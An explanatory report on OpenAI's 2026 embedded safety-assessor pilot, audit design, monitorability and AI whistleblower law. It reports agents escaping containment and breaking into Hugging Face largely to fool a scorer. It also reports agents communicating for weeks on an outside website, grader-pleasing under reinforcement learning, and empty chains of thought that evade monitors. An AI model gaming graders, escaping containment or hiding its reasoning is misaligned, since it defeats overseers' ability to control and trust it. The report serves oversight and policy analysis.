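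*Auditors may be captured.* They can have personal as well as financial ties to a company. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. There is no sign that this tie has affected METR's findings, but it belongs in a public register of interests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI. These critics may suspect the opposite bias, that the evaluators exaggerate the danger.

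Using a wider range of auditors would address both complaints better than looking only for people with no connections, because there are too few experts to be that selective. Auditors should also publish enough of their methods for someone with different sympathies to check their work.

*A clean report may give false assurance.* The public thinks a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference they call the expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every AI audit report include its assurance level, what it left out, and the assumptions behind its conclusions. In a level 1 report, auditors might say only that they found no evidence of one particular dangerous ability in three weeks of testing.

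Careful wording will help the people who read the report, but many more will see a headline saying that the model passed. This objection is the hardest to answer, and it applies most to short, cheap audits, which miss the most and can produce the same headline. It is a weaker argument against having any audits, because without them the public would have only the company's own assurance.

### A checklist

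An audit of OpenAI or any other developer deserves more trust the more of these questions have the answer yes:

- Can the auditors ask to widen the scope, and publish any refusal?
- Can they run the relevant models themselves, including unreleased ones?
- Do they choose which transcripts, training data, code and records to inspect, and can they interview staff in private?
- Could they publish a harsh report without endangering their income or their access?
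- Do they disclose their financial and personal ties to the company?
- Did the company commit to publication before anyone knew the result?
- Can the auditors say publicly when a redaction has removed something important?
- Do they have enough time for the question, and do they return when the systems change?
- Does the full report go to people who can stop a release, and must the company answer it by a set date?
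- Does the public version state what the auditors did not check?

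## Has OpenAI done what the letter asked?

OpenAI has done part of it. In November 2026 it agreed to bring in four outside organisations, including METR, which the three researchers had feared it would drop. But these "embedded assessors", as OpenAI calls them, have much less access than employees, and by early December one of them had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed its work further. On the letter's other two requests, OpenAI has released some data that may be relevant to monitorability and set rules for how staff may talk to the assessors, though those rules fall well short of the open dialogue the researchers wanted.

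### What OpenAI had promised

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's principles. Anthropic was the first to promise independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR quotes his phrase both as "employee level" and as "employee-like access", and neither version makes clear which employee's access he meant.

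People in the field read the pledge broadly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI governance research group GovAI, took the companies to be offering access to their internal systems, staff and documentation. Apollo understood the offer to cover training, evaluation and deployment, though it had an interest in a broad reading because it was a likely candidate for the work. Still, it is reasonable for outsiders who are promised an employee's access to expect to talk to employees.

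OpenAI began adding conditions on 22 September, ten days after Altman's post, when it published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The document set out four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI expected several assessors to divide the work according to their expertise. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI proposed "grey box" access, which usually means that testers see some but not all of a system's workings.

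The document came out before the dismissals, and its plan already included the narrow, divided assignments that critics later objected to. OpenAI therefore did not introduce these limits in response to the dismissals, though it may have added others afterwards.

When OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November, it said the programme met commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, according to Mowshowitz. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the Accord, but he read the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger promise. He also wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, so he apparently considers the Accord voluntary.

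In October, Koch (2026) criticized White House policy in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that OpenAI's firings had just shown why self-policing was dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so is not neutral. But the November announcement gives the argument some support, because OpenAI had made two promises and was able to choose which one to be judged by.

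### What the four organisations will examine

OpenAI says the assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It lists model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which is a sensible place to start because the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

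Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has turned this into four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert those mechanisms.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
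3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, an assessor who finds no subversion in tests or everyday use has weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. Astra's short and sometimes empty chains of thought make this a practical concern.

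There is also some reason to doubt the first claim. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, a model can increasingly favour what its grader rewards over the user's instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. That isn't subversion in itself, but a habit of pleasing the grader can lead to serious misconduct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so largely to fool a scorer they believed was checking their work.

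Apollo will have far more time than the outsiders had in the summer. Six people working full-time for four months would spend roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Apollo spent three days on its last look at Astra and could draw no firm conclusion from the results. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised to give Apollo selected models, both public and unreleased, along with training data, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

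METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and in tests. This is a substantial gain over the summer, when METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. METR sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI chose the run, but choosing the largest left it little room to pick a flattering example.

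OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment that would test its monitoring. In an earlier exercise, METR tried to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the evaluations OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming a score instead of doing the task. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with the raw chains of thought. They will also see many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, and they can run some of their own tests.

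This assessment could matter more than its size suggests, because OpenAI justified releasing Astra with evidence from its own evaluations that the model behaves well. If those evaluations miss deception, OpenAI has a weaker case for releasing the next model on the same grounds. But Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December and including Christmas and New Year.

Goodfire's role differs from the others'. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and will use its own software to help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

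Goodfire's work could still be very useful, because auditors need methods that don't depend on a model's written reasoning, and Goodfire's are among the candidates. But finding faults so that a client can fix them is consulting, and it shouldn't count towards the promise of outside auditors. That leaves three organisations doing something like an audit.

GovAI recommended that embedded assessments begin with at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. The three assessors cover alignment well, and METR may cover monitoring. They might also touch on security controls, but none has containment as its announced subject. Security controls failed when OpenAI's agents reached the internet and took over an internal service, and OpenAI's own September document had proposed testing how agents interact with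 access controls and sandboxes.

### The terms

OpenAI has six protocols, one each for scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication. Transluce has set out its own terms in the most detail, so they show most clearly how the protocols work in practice. The other organisations' terms may differ.

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. In the summer, a similar right to describe what was missing probably helped persuade OpenAI to hand over about a thousand more transcripts.

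The assessors work at OpenAI's offices. In Transluce's case, OpenAI supplies the devices and pays for the computing. This lowers the risk of leaks, but it also means Transluce tests OpenAI's models on equipment OpenAI controls.

If OpenAI and Transluce disagree, for instance over a redaction, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

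This is more than the researchers asked for, and it means a bad finding will at least reach people who can halt a release. But Transluce lists no deadline for the committee or the company to respond. The committee also belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so no outsider rules on disputes over redactions.

The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. Apollo's team can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance and can ask for permission to talk to others. If anyone else approaches the team, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reported.

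Even in an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning about a model, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this in a statement or find a record of the warning itself. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

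There is a decent reason for such a rule, since engineers misremember things and may be wrong about what another team did. A published audit ought to rest on more than an informal remark. But the rule is most likely to exclude information that the company doesn't want to confirm. It would do less damage if the assessors could search the company's internal messages for supporting evidence.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who comes on site, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, though OpenAI could abuse it to keep out a tough critic. The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an auditor and the company it audits. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on its length. These rules matter because the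 field is so small. For example, Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had just fired, was a founding member of Apollo.

The biggest improvement is in what assessors can publish. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. The approval rule was still in force in June 2026, when METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Five months later, Transluce could publish a list of its terms and state that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

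OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion if that evidence is confidential. Readers would then see the conclusion without the evidence, plus a note from Apollo on how much the omission matters.

Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models, however alarming or carefully worded. If Transluce found that an internal model had tendencies like those behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 contracts treated unreleased models in much the same way, and the new terms have improved least on this point.

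The protocols also include a "responsible disclosure" period. The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before making it public. The delay makes sense for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because publishing it at once would help people misuse the model. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewards deception, which outsiders can't exploit in the same way. If the delay is long enough, OpenAI could also release a model before the public hears what the assessors found.

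### Promise and delivery

The letter cited Altman's pledge and asked OpenAI to honour it, so its wording is a reasonable standard for the programme.

| Criterion | What the letter asked for | What the programme provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" access | Selected models, data and records for each assessment, and conversations with approved staff |
| Scope | No cut in the auditors' scope | A separate subject for each organisation; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
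| Funding | No condition | Transluce takes no payment and METR refuses fees; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Publication | No condition | Assessors publish reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Duration | "Ongoing" | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

The programme falls short of the letter's conditions on access and duration. It does best on funding and publication, for which the letter set no conditions. GovAI had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If that assessment happens and leads to a third round, it would be fair to call the programme "ongoing".

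### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots." She added that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another.

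The record of the summer supports her. OpenAI's worst errors before the Hugging Face attack were made by staff, who saw the warning signs and let the test continue. To learn why nobody stopped the agents, an assessor needs to talk to the people on call that week or read their messages to each other, because model transcripts reveal a lot about the agents but very little about the staff's decisions. OpenAI has a case against giving assessors access to all of its Slack, since plenty of it is private or irrelevant, but it could still open the channels where staff discuss safety alerts.

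Korbak wrote on X that embedded auditors can serve their purpose only with an employee's access, and not if the company has hired them for "a specific job". He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but his distinction is a good one. An employee who notices something odd elsewhere in the company can go and look, while an assessor with a fixed assignment has to ask permission first and may never get access.

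OpenAI defends this as a beginning. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Ahmad wrote on X that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that matter most for testing its safety claims.

Starting small is reasonable with something this new, especially when a leak could expose the design of an unreleased model. The access is also deep in places. Few outsiders have ever been able to examine checkpoints from a leading company's largest training run. The point about standards is weaker. There is no agreed standard for embedded work in particular, but Transluce will report its conditions using AEF-1, a published standard on the minimum conditions evaluators need. GovAI and Apollo had also published detailed proposals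 by the end of September, and OpenAI could have adopted more of them.

The defence also doesn't explain the pledge. If four narrow pilots were the most OpenAI could safely manage in November, Altman should not have promised employee-level access in September, or should have said it would take a year or more.

Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists and considers its organisations credible and its questions worthwhile, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes OpenAI will use it as a step towards the fuller version. That seems about right, since the programme lets outsiders do much more than they could at OpenAI in June but is modest compared with what Altman promised.

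The dispute with Apollo slightly weakens the hopeful reading. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, which may be why it calls the work a pilot "towards" one.

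If Meinke is right, OpenAI is offering less than it announced. An assessor confined to part of one model's training couldn't properly examine three of Apollo's four claims, which concern tests, internal use and the detectability of reasoning. Even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to several models. The work has two stages, and Apollo plans a separate report on training, so OpenAI may have meant only the first stage. But Meinke spoke of the full scope, and he would probably know what his team has asked for.

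The complaint does show one of the new terms being used. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its assessment, and Apollo's head of research criticised them within three weeks of the announcement. Under the 2025 contract terms, the conditions would have been confidential.

Apollo has not yet published either of its reports, and Transluce's six weeks are just beginning. Work at Anthropic is further along. In early November, outside evaluators published a report on how much the company was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR says the report has prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. The first reports from OpenAI's assessors will be a better test of the programme than its terms, and the first thing to check in them will be the list of what each organisation asked for and did not get.

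### Monitorability and contact with outside groups

In the second half of November OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though it had been choosing among ten equally likely options each time. Ordinary prose scores fairly low, and garbled or private shorthand scores high.

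This matters for monitorability because Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors warned in 2025 that training could push a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. If an ordinary language model assigns lower probability to each new generation's chains of thought, that drift may be under way. Publishing such figures regularly would let outsiders follow the trend without seeing the reasoning itself.

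Perplexity would miss most of what went wrong with Astra, though, because a short chain of thought in plain English can have low perplexity and reveal almost nothing. So can a fluent justification that has little to do with why the model gave its answer. Catching these problems requires testing whether a monitor can work out what the model did. Apollo's fourth claim and METR's proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitors both come closer to that.

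Data and tests are also different from the restraint the letter asked for. The position OpenAI published with Astra still permits some further decline, up to a limit. Better measurements would help people see when OpenAI is near that limit, if OpenAI says where the limit is.

The researchers' third request was for open dialogue with outside safety groups under clear rules. The November protocols make the rules somewhat clearer. Employees on an approved list can talk to Apollo, and if an employee isn't on the list, Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation. If Korbak had worked under written rules like these in August, there might be less argument now about whether he broke a rule.

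They do much less for openness. A worried employee who is not on the list can't speak to Apollo in confidence about anything substantive. Few employees are likely to put their names forward less than two months after OpenAI fired three colleagues in a dispute partly about outside contacts.

The protocols also cover only the four embedded assessors. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was reportedly at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation, is not one of them. The protocols also would not have covered Balesni's talks with other AI companies about limits on unmonitorable designs. Anyone who takes over that work will need separate rules on what they may share and with whom.

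## Does the law require outside audits, or protect staff who talk to auditors?

No American statute in force in December 2026 requires OpenAI to give outside auditors access. The whistleblower laws that apply to AI companies list whom an employee can safely tell, and private evaluators such as METR are not included. For now, OpenAI mostly decides how much access auditors get and how freely staff can talk to them.

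### State and European law

The most important state law for OpenAI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties to assess them. When it releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that they weren't involved.

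However, SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding. A developer must comply with its own framework, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI promised auditors employee-level access in that framework, it would be legally required to provide it. It could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Altman made his pledge in a post on X, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

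The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have made large developers retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators dropped this requirement along with the bill's whistleblower protections. Developers must instead report how far outside evaluators were involved, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

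Illinois is the first state to require audits. Under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must have an independent third party audit them every year starting 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

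Skadden describes the Illinois audits as checks on compliance, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. The company would also choose its own auditor.

The European Union goes further in some ways. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but doesn't specify whether insiders or outsiders must do the testing. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, commits companies to using qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

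None of this requires a company to host auditors for months. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Proposals in Washington

A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This is the nearest thing to a federal audit rule, but Congress has passed no audit requirement. Koch wrote that President Trump called the White House Accord, which includes a similar commitment, "morally binding". The administration may still be able to pressure companies. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that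 needs this informal approval has good reason to meet the audit deadline, even if no one could fine it for being late.

Before the dismissals, Senator Richard Blumenthal had called for outside audits to be required by law. On 9 September, three days before Altman's pledge, Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman that the summer's events showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight". Blumenthal objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. He asked whether OpenAI had denied them any information, why it had given them data for such a short period, and whether they had seen the full logs of how it ran and instructed its agents.

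He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. Such a list would address the main weakness of a voluntary investigation: outsiders can't ask for records of an incident they have never heard of. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. METR and Redwood's remit didn't cover that broader pattern, but an auditor with a legal right to incident records could have asked for all of them.

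Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, but a letter from one senator can't compel a reply. The bill he was promoting, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is not law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would require large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance with the bill's transparency rules. In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would also require independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support.

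By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare:

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as release; federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
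| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could go ahead. The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what the three researchers asked for, since it would put evaluators inside companies and have them test models before internal use. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

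Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require outside testing and evaluators inside AI laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. People who use that phrase worry that established companies will shape rules so that newcomers can't afford to follow them.

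Audits alone don't seem expensive enough to support this objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's main duties, would spend about 0.1% of that revenue on a basic audit. A law with the same threshold would exempt smaller companies. The objection is stronger against licensing, because a long wait for approval could ruin a young company with only one product, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models. It would also be stronger if the leading companies helped decide who gets a licence to audit.

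### Whom an employee can tell

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

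The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate "because they focus on illegal activity", as LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes them. Many of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* quotes their request that companies not retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". METR would fit that description well. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee.

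Lawmakers have since taken up much of the letter's argument about legal but dangerous conduct, but they have not added the independent organisation. The table shows the two California laws in force and the main federal bill.

| Law | Whom an employee can tell | What the information must concern |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules |
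| California's general whistleblower law (in force) | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem | A violation of law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to act | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |

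In each case, the employee only needs to reasonably believe that the information shows such a problem. METR doesn't fit any of these lists, because it is a private nonprofit, not a public authority, and its staff don't hold positions of authority at OpenAI.

SB 53's protections are also limited to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to show a danger on that scale, but could also have relied on evidence that OpenAI was breaking its own published framework.

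The federal bill has a lower threshold and also covers former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, considered the amendment the protections' best chance of a vote. Neither version had become law by then.

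Illinois's new law includes whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the law doesn't take effect until January. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the whistleblower section of that federal act covers only violations of federal law. That limit would bring back the problem the 2024 letter complained about.

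### One document, three recipients

Suppose an engineer on OpenAI's safety staff finds a document showing that the company switched off monitoring for agents in a hacking test, contrary to its published framework. She reasonably believes this is dangerous and sends the document to a federal regulator, her manager and an assessor at METR. OpenAI has not given her permission to share it with METR.

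The copy to the regulator has the clearest protection. A federal regulator is a "federal authority" under SB 53, and she can report a breach of the published framework. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would also protect her, but only if she showed that the problem met its definition. Breaking a framework required by California does not violate federal law, so she would probably have to argue that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial danger.

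Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, warn that this wording could let an employer claim that almost any response, however superficial, was appropriate. They want Congress to remove the condition, so that an employee would need to show only the danger.

SB 53 and the federal bill treat an employee's report to her manager much like a report to the regulator, but protection from dismissal doesn't mean that the manager will act. According to a letter from twenty House Democrats that cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity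 incidents’*). An employee who gets an answer like that has reason to want an outside expert to look at the evidence.

Neither text gives the copy to METR such protection. The federal bill protects people who assist an investigation only if it is conducted by Congress, the Justice Department, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency, so an investigation that OpenAI invited METR to carry out wouldn't count. If OpenAI had told the engineer to give METR the document, she would be doing her job and wouldn't need whistleblower law, though she would need proof of her instructions.

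Sending a copy to METR could also weaken her position on the other two. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is demanding, but OpenAI could argue that it fired her only for giving confidential material to METR. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason, and might look at the company's policy and how it had treated other employees who broke it.

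An employee's legal protection may depend on whether the auditor works for the government. An employee who gave the document to a federal evaluator stationed at OpenAI, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would be disclosing it to a federal authority. Under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Act, the auditor might be a private organisation doing much the same work, and the employee could lose that protection unless the law named such organisations as recipients.

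### Why the laws leave evaluators out

There are good reasons not to let employees send secrets to any group that calls itself an evaluator. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that legislators have to weigh useful disclosures against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets. The law can help protect secrets sent to a government office. For example, SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before sharing a report. A private evaluator may have promised confidentiality in a contract, but the public can't easily check the terms or whether the evaluator's security is good enough.

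Congress could solve part of the problem by licensing verification organisations, protecting employees who disclose information to them, and requiring the organisations to keep secrets safe. Employees would know which organisations they could approach, and companies would have some assurance about how those organisations handled the information. Such a rule could cover a safety warning without protecting an employee who sent an auditor a whole set of model designs.

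Gitau and colleagues suggest a broader change. They would protect disclosures to the public, the press or the research community if an employee had reported a problem and nobody had acted adequately within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. This might cover a report to METR, as part of the research community. Classified information would stay excluded. They acknowledge that direct protection for public disclosures would be new in the United States, although other countries have versions of it.

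The federal bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but this may not help an employee who is too afraid to make one. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable. American securities regulators already treat using an agreement that impedes reporting as a violation in itself. A similar rule for AI would let regulators act before anyone had risked their job.

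The twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, called Korbak, Balesni and Wang "apparent whistleblowers" in their 29 October letter to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The lawmakers' description isn't a ruling under any statute. A public promise from Altman might reassure some staff, but they would still be relying on OpenAI to keep it.

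Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill would not protect evaluators' own staff from retaliation by the company they evaluate, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. OpenAI doesn't pay METR's researchers, so on this reading the bill would not protect a METR researcher working at OpenAI from retaliation by the company if the researcher discovered that it had misreported a test result to a regulator.

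The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, is a useful precedent. The Labor Department initially read it so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also protected contractors' employees. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would protect METR's staff at OpenAI, but an OpenAI employee who gave them a document would be protected only if METR were also on the list of approved recipients.

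## How does the allegation bear on the case for outside audits?

The law leaves OpenAI to decide both how much an auditor may see and whether an employee told an auditor too much. The company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang while it was still working out its terms for auditors, so people on both sides have treated the dismissals as evidence about audits. The dismissals are very little evidence of whether OpenAI needs auditors, but they matter more for how audits should work, especially how staff may talk to auditors and who decides when an employee has said too much.

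### If the charges are true, is the call for audits weaker?

Even if the researchers leaked OpenAI's secrets, they could still be right about how to make the company safer. How much the allegation could weaken the letter depends on which of its claims rest on their word. Readers can check some claims without trusting any of the three researchers, because Altman made his pledge in public, OpenAI itself measured the fall in monitorability, and METR and Redwood published what they found in the summer.

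Readers do have to take other claims on trust. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI had encouraged its staff to draw on outside experts, that they followed the norms of the time, and that their former colleagues are now afraid. If OpenAI showed that one of the researchers had secretly passed on model designs, these claims would deserve less weight. They mostly support the recommendation on open dialogue with outside groups, so the charges could weaken the case for that recommendation most.

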